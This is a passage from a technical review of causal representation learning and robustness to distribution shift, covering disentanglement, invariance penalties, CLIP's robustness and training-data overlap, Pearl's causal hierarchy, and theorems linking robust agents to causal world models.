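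Montero and colleagues then removed the part of the network that infers the factors and gave the true factors to the part that draws. This network had a lower average error than the others but still could not draw a square on the right. They reached the same conclusion with a second data set, of coloured three-dimensional shapes. Success in the first case is weak evidence, since a network can achieve it by imitating very similar training images.

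This shows that having the right variables is not enough for every task. They could still be useful for prediction, because drawing a picture is a different problem from naming what is in it. A classifier given the true shape as an input could easily label a square correctly wherever it appeared. But in practice a network would first have to infer the shape from the picture, and it may get this wrong if its training data had no squares on the right. Recovering the variables in the training environments therefore does not guarantee recovering them in a new one.

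In 2021, Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches in a similar way. According to *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), the approaches had moderate success on some artificial images but much less on more realistic images and on harder kinds of generalization. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the wider literature as divided, with some studies finding no necessary link between disentanglement and success on new combinations and others finding a benefit in particular settings.

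### Correlated factors

Most work on disentanglement looks for independent factors, but causal variables often depend on one another. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a knife and fork, which usually appear together but should be kept separate in a useful representation. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble and colleagues studied how methods that look for independence handle correlated factors. One of their models separated the uncorrelated factors well but left the two correlated ones, an object's size and the angle of view, entangled.

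For example, suppose that body height h and foot size f both have mean zero and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so the usual penalty on dependence between factors will favor "overall size" and "proportion" over height and foot size. Predictions get worse when the correlation changes. For a person with h = −1 and f = 2, overall size is above average, so a model that uses it in place of height will treat a short person as tall. Separating correlated factors matters most when their correlation changes, but the penalty discourages it.

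*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) proposes a different penalty, which requires the parts of the representation to be independent only among examples with the same values of the correlated attributes. The paper reports that the resulting representations are robust to changes in correlation. However, the method learns from labels for the attributes, so someone must already have identified the variables.

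### The strongest positive result

The best evidence that disentanglement helps under shift comes from *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020). Its dataset contains a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, and 1,809 photographs of the real robot. The simulated images vary in seven factors: the finger's three joint angles, and the cube's position in two directions, rotation and colour. Some factors depend on one another because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor.

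They trained 1,080 variational autoencoders, half of them on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. Of the models trained on pairs, 29% scored above 99% on a measure of disentanglement, while the models trained without pairs stayed entangled. This agrees with the impossibility theorem and shows that the right kind of extra information can make disentanglement possible on fairly complex images.

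Dittadi and colleagues then trained a simple model on top of each representation to estimate the factors, and tested it under distribution shift. In one test, the model was trained on images of red cubes and had to locate cubes of seven other colours. In another, it was trained on simulated images and tested on real photographs. Overall, disentanglement was a good predictor of accuracy under shift.

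A plausible reason is that if colour has its own coordinate, that coordinate is constant while all the cubes are red, so the predictor learns nothing from it. A new colour then changes only that coordinate, whereas in an entangled representation it can change every coordinate. Suppose, for example, that the coordinates are position plus colour and position minus colour, and red has the value 0. Either coordinate alone gives the exact position of a red cube, but a decision tree that relies on the first will be wrong by 1 for every cube whose colour has the value 1.

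The result has some limits. In the colour test, the representation had been trained on every colour, and only the predictor on top of it had not. All 1,080 models were variants of one method, so the study compares the representations only with one another, not with an ordinary network trained to predict the factors directly from pixels. Among the models trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also reconstructed the images more accurately, which may account for part of their advantage. Finally, the task was to predict the same factors that the representation had separated, which is the most favourable task for a disentangled representation.

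Locatello and colleagues also tested whether a predictor needs fewer examples to learn a task from disentangled representations, as it should if they make the task simpler. They divided each predictor's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000 and found that this ratio did not reliably rise with disentanglement. They warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so the test was weak.

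### Choosing an invariance instead of recovering the variables

Some recent work under the name of causal representation learning no longer tries to recover the hidden variables. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* starts from the fact that different causal structures call for different invariances. For a representation φ(X), a target Y and an environment E, it considers three:

| Assumed structure | What must be independent of the environment |
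|---|---|
| The target causes the features | φ(X), among examples with the same Y |
| The features cause the target, and a hidden confounder affects the features | Y, among examples with the same φ(X) |
| A hidden confounder affects the target and some of its effects | φ(X) |

The second is essentially the condition behind IRM. Imposing the wrong condition can force a model to discard useful information. The method therefore measures how badly the representation violates each condition and, during training, shifts weight towards the one that is easiest to satisfy. The paper argues that a representation that predicts well can satisfy only the right condition. It reports that the method identified the true structure in simulations and, on Colored MNIST, beat methods that impose a single fixed condition. The method only chooses among three causal diagrams, and it still needs labelled environments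 that differ in enough ways.

The argument that only the right condition is achievable does not hold for every data set. In the original Colored MNIST, about half of the images are red in every environment, so colour alone satisfies the third condition. Colour is also the better predictor in training. A method that ended up enforcing the third condition could therefore keep relying on colour, while either of the other two conditions would exclude it.

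## Large and varied training data as an alternative

Another response to distribution shift is to change the training data and keep the training method the same. If the training pictures show cows on grass, sand, snow and concrete, the background reveals little about the animal, and using it does little to reduce the average error that training minimizes. This approach doesn't require anyone to find the causal variables, label the environments or know which features are spurious.

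### How variation weakens a spurious feature

The linear example with one cause X₁ and one effect X₂ = kY + noise shows the mechanism. When the slope k was 1 in all the training data and the noise variance s was 15, least squares put a weight of 15/16 on the effect. Now pool many environments in which k varies around 1 with a standard deviation of τ. The weights become

$$\text{weight on the effect} = \frac{15}{16 + 30\tau^2} \qquad \text{weight on the cause} = 1 - \text{weight on the effect}$$

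In the pooled data, the variation in k acts like extra noise in X₂, so the effect predicts the target less accurately. The last two columns give the squared error in a new environment, first with the slope at its training average and then with the slope reversed.

| Spread τ of the slope in training | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
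| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 109.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 65.1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 11.9 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Causal rule | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

At τ = 2, ordinary training learns almost the same rule as IRMv1 with λ = 10,000. IRMv1 needed only two environments, but it also needed environment labels. More data with k = 1 would not help, because least squares gives a weight of 15/16 even with unlimited data.

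Pooling also does better than the causal rule here if k varies in future as it did in training. The pooled rule's average error is then 15 times its weight on the cause, which is always below the causal rule's 15. It relies on the effect only as much as the variation in training justifies.

However, variation between environments does not always make a model rely less on a feature. In Colored MNIST, the colour takes only two values, so ordinary training depends only on how often the colour disagrees with the label on average. Two equally large environments with 10% and 50% disagreement give the same pooled data as two with 30% each. The most accurate rule on the pooled data stops following the colour only when the average exceeds 25%, the error rate of the shape. IRM's original constraint can exclude colour even when the disagreement rates are 10% and 20%, because it compares the environments.

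Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that a large shift between training environments explains why ordinary training sometimes does as well as invariance methods. Their linear example resembles the one above, but they change the noise in the effect instead of its slope. If the noise terms of the target and the effect have variances v_Y and v₂, the pooled weight on the effect is

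$$\frac{\sum_e v_Y^e}{\sum_e v_Y^e + \sum_e v_2^e}$$

In the paper's simulations, v_Y is always 1. The weight is 0.33 when v₂ runs from 1 to 3 over three environments, and 0.06 when it runs from 1 to 30 over thirty. (The paper averages the weights of separate fits, which would give 0.36 and 0.10.) But a single environment with v₂ = 15.5 would also give 0.06, because the effect loses weight when it is noisier on average, whether or not the environments differ.

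Their theorem for noise-free labels has a similar weakness. It assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most α between any two of E environments. It then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments in which the learned rule is far from the correct one is at most

$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}$$

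for α up to log((E − 1)/2). The bound falls as α rises, from which Zheng and Teng conclude that larger shifts help. But α is only an upper limit, so environments that hardly differ also satisfy the assumption for a large α and get the same low bound. The appendix also cites Fano's lemma, which gives a minimum error rate, not the maximum that the theorem claims.

Their experiments on Colored MNIST are more informative. The table shows percentage accuracy in the environment where colour disagrees with the label in 90% of cases.

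| Method | Trained at 10% and 20% disagreement | Trained at 10% and 50% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.3 | 49.5 |
| V-REx | 28.0 | 49.4 |
| IRM | 15.2 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Ordinary training improved by 21 points but only reached chance accuracy. Colour disagreed with the label in 30% of cases on average, so the best rule for the pooled data should already follow shape and score 75%. The grayscale network's accuracy of about 65% suggests why ordinary training did not learn that rule. That network's predictions from shape were wrong in about 35% of cases, so colour was still the better cue.

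IRM gained twice as much from the wider range as ordinary training did. Swapping the colours of the test images then changed IRM's accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 27 for ordinary training. In this experiment, varied data made the invariance penalty more useful instead of replacing it.

### Effective robustness

Researchers cannot set the slopes in real photographs, so they compare models that learned from different collections. Comparing accuracy under shift is not enough, because it usually rises with ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it has lost much more. They therefore defined the effective robustness of a model f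 as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\right)$$

where β is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from the model's ordinary accuracy. They estimated β by fitting a curve to 78 standard models trained on ImageNet. A model on this curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models included standard ones, 86 that used a technique meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions included natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

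Almost none of the robustness techniques helped on these two sets. Robustness to artificial changes such as blur and noise was only weakly correlated (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points, and another trained on the same collection had 1.1.

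In a more controlled test, Taori and colleagues trained models on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell as the data shrank, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change, and training on fewer classes gave the same result. They concluded that robustness would probably require new algorithms, since most of the gap remained even with a thousand times more data. Their comparison did not include IRM or other domain generalization methods.

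### CLIP and the source of its robustness

In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training uses a contrastive loss, which makes the representations of an image and its own caption similar and those of mismatched pairs different. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

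CLIP was much more robust than earlier models. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6. The difference was larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. A small version of CLIP scored 63% on ImageNet photographs and 42% on the drawings. The trend for ImageNet models predicts only about 14% on the drawings, even for a model that scores 68% on the photographs.

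CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for its robustness: the number of images, the choice of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used in classification and the contrastive loss. They took the earlier experiments with fractions of ImageNet as evidence against the first.

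"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of captions on 463,622 ImageNet images, using their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. It compared a network trained on these images with the text to one trained on the same images with class labels. Both followed the same trend under most shifts, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

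They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness almost without language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training gives extra robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify 1.7 million of them, using labels from a simple search for class names in the captions.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
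|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels from a word search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials, changing the phrases did no better than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting researchers use varied images that nobody has labelled.

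This evidence more strongly supports the claim that the choice of training images matters than the claim that their diversity does. The experiments replaced ImageNet with a collection that differed in its variety, its subjects and how people had selected the images. The experiments also don't show whether the new images taught the model something general or resembled the test images.

### Test images in the training data

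Drawings are a new environment for a model trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, but they are common on the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the drawings that had no similar image in its training data, and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy.

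To measure how much these images mattered, the researchers removed them and trained again:

1. They started from about 200 million LAION images without duplicates and added the ImageNet training set.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using an existing CLIP model to measure similarity.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
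4. They trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend for ImageNet models predicts about 14%, so roughly 85% of CLIP's advantage remained. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing the close matches for six test sets at once gave similar results.

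But the procedure left many drawings in the data. For a drawing of a dog in the test set, it would remove very similar dog drawings, while drawings of cats and chairs could stay. The model could therefore still learn what drawings look like in general.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous to build and check automatic classifiers. They found that at least 6.4% of the images left by the earlier procedure, or about 11 million, were renditions. They then selected 57 million natural images, using a threshold that gave 98% precision on validation data, and trained CLIP only on these. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. The table shows average accuracy for training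 sets of 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when they were removed from its training data. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restored that accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point, so the missing renditions must explain most of the loss. Increasing the size of the training set did not compensate for their absence. On most rendition sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random selection of the same size, whether both used 4 million images or 57 million.

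But on three test sets of unusual photographs, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the natural-only model kept all of CLIP's effective robustness. Natural images also helped models learn new styles. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The two sets of results are consistent if CLIP learns a style from examples of some objects and applies it to others. The first procedure removed the closest drawings of each test object but left other examples of the style, and CLIP kept most of its robustness. The second removed the style, and CLIP's performance dropped to roughly the level of ImageNet models. Broad training data therefore helped on drawings mainly because it included drawings, so the test environment was no longer unseen. This is useful when future data resemble something on the web, but it is not domain generalization in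 the strict sense.

Some models cope with images that are very unlikely to be in their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the distorted pictures were about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for an older set of blurred and noisy pictures. Li and colleagues had 58 vision models and 19 people sort the pictures into 16 categories. The models did much worse on average than on the older distortions, and their performance varied widely. But the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants, so robustness to unfamiliar images does not always require training on examples of the same distortion.

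### More data or more kinds of data

Later experiments separated the amount of data from its variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognize two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and tested them on combinations absent from training. More images of the same combinations did not help, but more colours, shapes and combinations did. With little variety, the networks relied on spurious features. With a lot, they developed representations in which each property contributes a separate part:

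$$u(\text{colour}, \text{shape}) = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}}$$

Under this structure, the representation of a red square equals that of a red circle plus a blue square minus a blue circle, so a network can place the red square correctly without having seen one. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations for each colour and shape are then enough to recognize all the others. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance on such tests but were far from perfect. Even LAION-400M lacks many plausible combinations, such as melted apples, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any dataset can.

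However, the training data may not have to cover everything. In *in-context learning*, a model receives a few solved examples of a task in its input and solves the next one without further training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers, the networks behind language models, on regression tasks from part of the possible range. Once the tasks covered angles up to about 120 degrees out of 180, the models also did well on the rest. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a similar threshold found by Raventós and colleagues. A model trained on too few kinds of task in effect picks the closest task it has memorized, but with enough kinds it approaches the best general method.

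*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) shows how a larger model can make matters worse when variety is missing. It analyses a model of depth L, trained on inputs that always have the same variances and correlations. With a single input whose variance in use is r times its variance in training, the formula for the error, relative to that of always predicting zero, reduces to

$$(1-r)^{2L}$$

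If r = 1.5, the relative error is 0.25 with one layer and 0.004 with four, so depth helps. If r = 3, the relative error grows from 4 with one layer to 256 with four, because the training variance is built into the model's weights and each layer amplifies the resulting error. Training on inputs whose pattern of correlations changes from task to task prevents this shortcut and pushes the model towards a method that works for any pattern.

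Varied training data also has a drawback. According to *The Illusion of Replacement*, Azizian and Hasan prove that choosing the mix of training tasks involves a trade-off between robustness to shift and the number of examples the model needs for each new task. Similarly, in the linear example, the wider spread of slopes protected the pooled rule against a reversal but raised its error at the usual slope.

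A similar pattern appears in language models that use software tools. *DIVE* (2026) compared two ways of changing the training data for such models and tested the models on unfamiliar tools. Increasing the number of subject areas from one to four, while keeping the total at 12,000 examples, gave larger and more consistent gains than adding more examples of the same kind. Adding examples mainly improved performance on familiar tasks, and at larger scale it widened the gap on most of the tests with unfamiliar tools.

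### Misleading backgrounds in large models

Drawings and distortions change an image without changing its correct label, so CLIP's success on them does not show that it ignores misleading features such as the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% over land. CLIPpy, a model trained on 12 million images instead of CLIP's 400 million, was less sensitive to the background. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not show that more data caused CLIP's greater sensitivity.

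The evidence from natural photographs is less clear. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimals, a set of photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds, and reports that every model was more than 5 points less accurate on the uncommon ones. But for some models the gap was nearly the same after the researchers separated the animals from their backgrounds, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy largely to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species.

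Increasing model size seems to help against some spurious features. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models could tell images of a class from misleading ones that only share something associated with it. Larger models consistently did better. CLIP also resisted spurious correlations better than simple classifiers, though it was worse at handling ambiguous words and text inside pictures.

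The problem persists in models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns from realistic questions, tested 15 large models, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples in which some of these patterns did not hold improved answers even on patterns absent from that training, but it lowered the models' overall performance.

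## What observation, text and interaction can teach a model about interventions

Varied training data prepare a model for changes that the data already contain. For example, a model that has seen many cows on sand can recognise another one without a causal theory. It is harder to see how data could prepare a model for an intervention that nobody has yet made, such as giving a drug to every patient. Purely observational data, which are collected without experimenting on the system, provably cannot do this without further assumptions. But the text used to train large models also reports experiments, and some models can now run experiments themselves.

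### What observational data leave open

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as what a cough indicates about a disease, doing covers questions such as what would happen to the disease if someone suppressed the cough, and imagining covers questions such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. A complete structural causal model can be used to answer questions in all three layers.

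In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every causal model, the answers in one layer do not determine the answers in the layers above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for any causal model, another one produces exactly the same observational data but gives a different answer about some intervention.

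One of their examples has two hidden coin flips, U₁ and U₂, a treatment X and a recovery Y, each equal to 0 or 1. **1**[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Model 1:} \quad X \leftarrow U_1 \qquad Y \leftarrow U_2$$

$$\text{Model 2:} \quad X \leftarrow \mathbf{1}[U_1 = U_2] \qquad Y \leftarrow U_1 + \mathbf{1}[X=1,\ U_1=0,\ U_2=1]$$

In Model 1 the treatment has no effect. The next table shows Model 2, with one row for each of four equally common kinds of patient.

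| U₁ | U₂ | Treatment X | Recovery Y | Recovery under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models produce the same records, in which each combination of treatment and recovery makes up a quarter of the patients. But if everyone received the treatment, half would recover in Model 1 and three quarters in Model 2. The difference comes from the patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, who never get the treatment but would benefit from it in Model 2.

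Another of their examples shows how misleading the records can be. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nobody records the resistance, but it usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give a drug for the disease to patients with high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of the others. But the drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest, so 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if nobody did. More records would only make the 74% and 32% estimates more precise.

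Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make causal inference from observation impossible, because an analyst can add causal assumptions to the data. In the drug example, it is enough to know that doctors choose by blood pressure and that nothing else affects both their choice and survival. Of the patients who took the drug, all those with high blood pressure survived, and so did 1.6% of the rest. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of the population, so the survival rate with everyone on the drug is

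$$0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.016 \approx 0.25$$

This is the correct answer. Every number in the sum comes from the records, but the assumption about how doctors choose does not.

A more powerful network does not remove the need for causal assumptions. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that a causal model built from neural networks can represent any structural causal model, including its answers about interventions. But the hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks, so some of them fit the observational data perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions.

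### Text that reports experiments

Pearl has argued that a system that only optimizes some property of observed data stays in the layer of seeing, whatever its objective. Language models learn passively, mostly by predicting the next word of text that other people wrote, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data need not be observational. A student who reads a paper about a chemistry experiment learns passively, but the paper reports what happened when somebody intervened. The web contains many such reports, from scientific articles to accounts of how someone debugged a program.

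A learner could pick up the results of particular experiments from such reports, or a general method of experimenting. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn the method this way. Each episode of their first task used a new system of five variables, A to E, with random causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the others. It was then given one variable to maximize and chose the best intervention for doing so. They trained a transformer only to predict the expert's actions, and it took no actions of its own until the test.

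In the training systems, D never influenced E, directly or through other variables. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E, so a learner that had memorized which variables usually matter would have failed. The learner earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or following correlations. As the hierarchy theorem would suggest, the learner had to intervene on the new system, not just observe it.

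A version with ten variables tested whether the learner could also choose its experiments. Only five variables mattered in each episode, and a signal marked which ones. The learner restricted its experiments to those five, even when they had never appeared together in training.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. The model received descriptions of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the reward came from picking the object that was unique in one particular property. Chinchilla could first change some objects and see which choices were rewarded. Its prompt contained four worked episodes, across which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. It succeeded in episodes that depended on the third property, but only if the worked episodes included explanations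 or reasoning.

Explanations could even make up for a perfect spurious correlation. In another experiment, the rewarding object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Some agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape. When a different object was later unique in each property, these agents chose the one with the unique shape.

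The conditions favoured the learner. The expert behaved almost perfectly and demonstrated exactly the kind of experiment the learner would need. The learner also had an unlimited supply of fresh examples and could intervene on every variable in the five-variable systems. Reports on the web are less reliable than the expert's demonstrations, and few people outside a laboratory can set each variable in turn. Lampinen and colleagues expect training that includes acting to produce more robust strategies than passive training alone.

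### What robust decisions reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any model that makes good decisions under a wide range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. This holds however the model was built or trained.

They measure performance by regret, which is the shortfall in expected reward compared with the best possible policy in the same environment. The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount or reversing its sign. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but gets no further training afterwards. For almost all tasks of the kind they study, the optimal decisions under all these shifts determine the causal graph and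 the probabilities of every variable that influences the reward.

The proof works by looking for the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. A made-up case shows the idea. An agent has to guess whether a patient is ill, without any information about that patient, and earns 1 for a correct guess. It should guess "ill" whenever the chance of illness is above one half. Let p be the chance of illness if everyone smokes. To find p, tell the agent that with probability q an intervention has made everyone smoke, and that otherwise an intervention has cured everyone. The chance of illness is then qp, so the agent should change its guess at

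$$q = \frac{1}{2p}$$

If the change comes at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. (If p is below one half, the alternative must be an intervention that makes everyone ill.) Repeating this with an intervention that stops everyone smoking gives the chance of illness without smoking. If the two chances differ, smoking affects the illness, and if they are equal, smoking has no effect on how common the illness is, even if smoking and illness are correlated in the population.

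The causal model recovered from an imperfect agent is less exact. If the agent's accuracy can be up to 5 percentage points below the best possible, it may change its guess too early or too late, so the estimate of p can lie anywhere between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

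Low regret is a stricter standard than low worst-case risk, which a predictor based on causal parents achieves. In the example with one cause and one effect of the target, the causal rule has a squared error of 15 whether the slope of the effect is 1 or −1. An agent that knows about the reversal can change the sign of the effect and reach an error of 0.94 in both environments, so the causal rule has a regret of about 14 in each. To do better, an agent has to know how the effect depends on the target, not only what the target's causes are.

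The theorem requires good performance under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those the agent cannot observe. No real system has passed such a test, and a classifier that only has to work on new backgrounds could do so with much less causal knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its reward, which fits diagnosis but not treatment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that, judging by its title, extends the result to decisions that alter those variables.

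The theorem also does not provide a way to build such an agent. If the training data and assumptions do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier trained on unlimited labelled data from one environment. Adapting it to shifts in both the features and the labels would require knowing whether the label causes the features or the reverse, and the joint distribution alone does not generally determine this.

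Richens and Everitt present their result as a justification for causal representation learning. The result shows that this degree of robustness requires causal knowledge, but not that a network needs separate parts for separate causes or a special training penalty. The causal model only has to be recoverable from the agent's decisions. In principle, a huge table listing the best decision for each intervention would satisfy the theorem. An ordinary network trained on sufficiently rich data could also satisfy it.

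### New goals and new environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents whose actions change the environment. The environment keeps its rules, but the agent has to pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its decisions then determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

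$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Richens and colleagues extract these probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down P.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 100 steps, so success at longer tasks implies a more accurate model. For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the bound for 100 steps is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. An agent that is good only at one-step goals need not have learned any of these probabilities.

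Richens and colleagues tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent became able to handle longer goals.

A model can predict the results of actions without being a full causal model. Suppose an agent knows that opening a valve raises the pressure and the temperature in a tank. It can plan without knowing whether the pressure raises the temperature or the valve affects the two separately. If someone installs a device that holds the pressure constant, the agent needs to know which is true. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

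Their proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. According to its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments.

### Recalling causes and inferring them

The theorems apply to agents that perform well under many interventions or at many goals. Researchers have to test existing language models to find out how much they can do, and a correct answer to a causal question can be weak evidence. A model that outputs "smoking causes cancer" may only be repeating its training data. Willig and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues quote, argued that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and will not generalize beyond it. In 2023 Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots", which became the best-known name for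 the objection.

A model can correctly answer a question about an intervention by recalling a known result, such as a clinical trial's finding on how a drug works. But recall cannot help with a system that nobody has studied, so tests of causal inference need systems that the model could not have read about.

Two benchmarks from 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder, put the necessary information in the question. In Corr2Cause, the model sees the correlations between some variables and must decide whether a causal claim follows from them. CLadder has questions from all three of Pearl's layers and checks the answers against a formal causal model. *Think Fast* (2026) includes a newer test of this type, with 5,250 questions about invented substances. For example, one rule is that Dextranol becomes active when Rexvultane is toxic, unless another nutrient blocks the effect. The model must name the one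 change that would produce a desired result, which in the hardest questions means tracing the effect back through 15 steps. The invented names prevent recall, but the test supplies the causal rules, so the model does not have to discover them.

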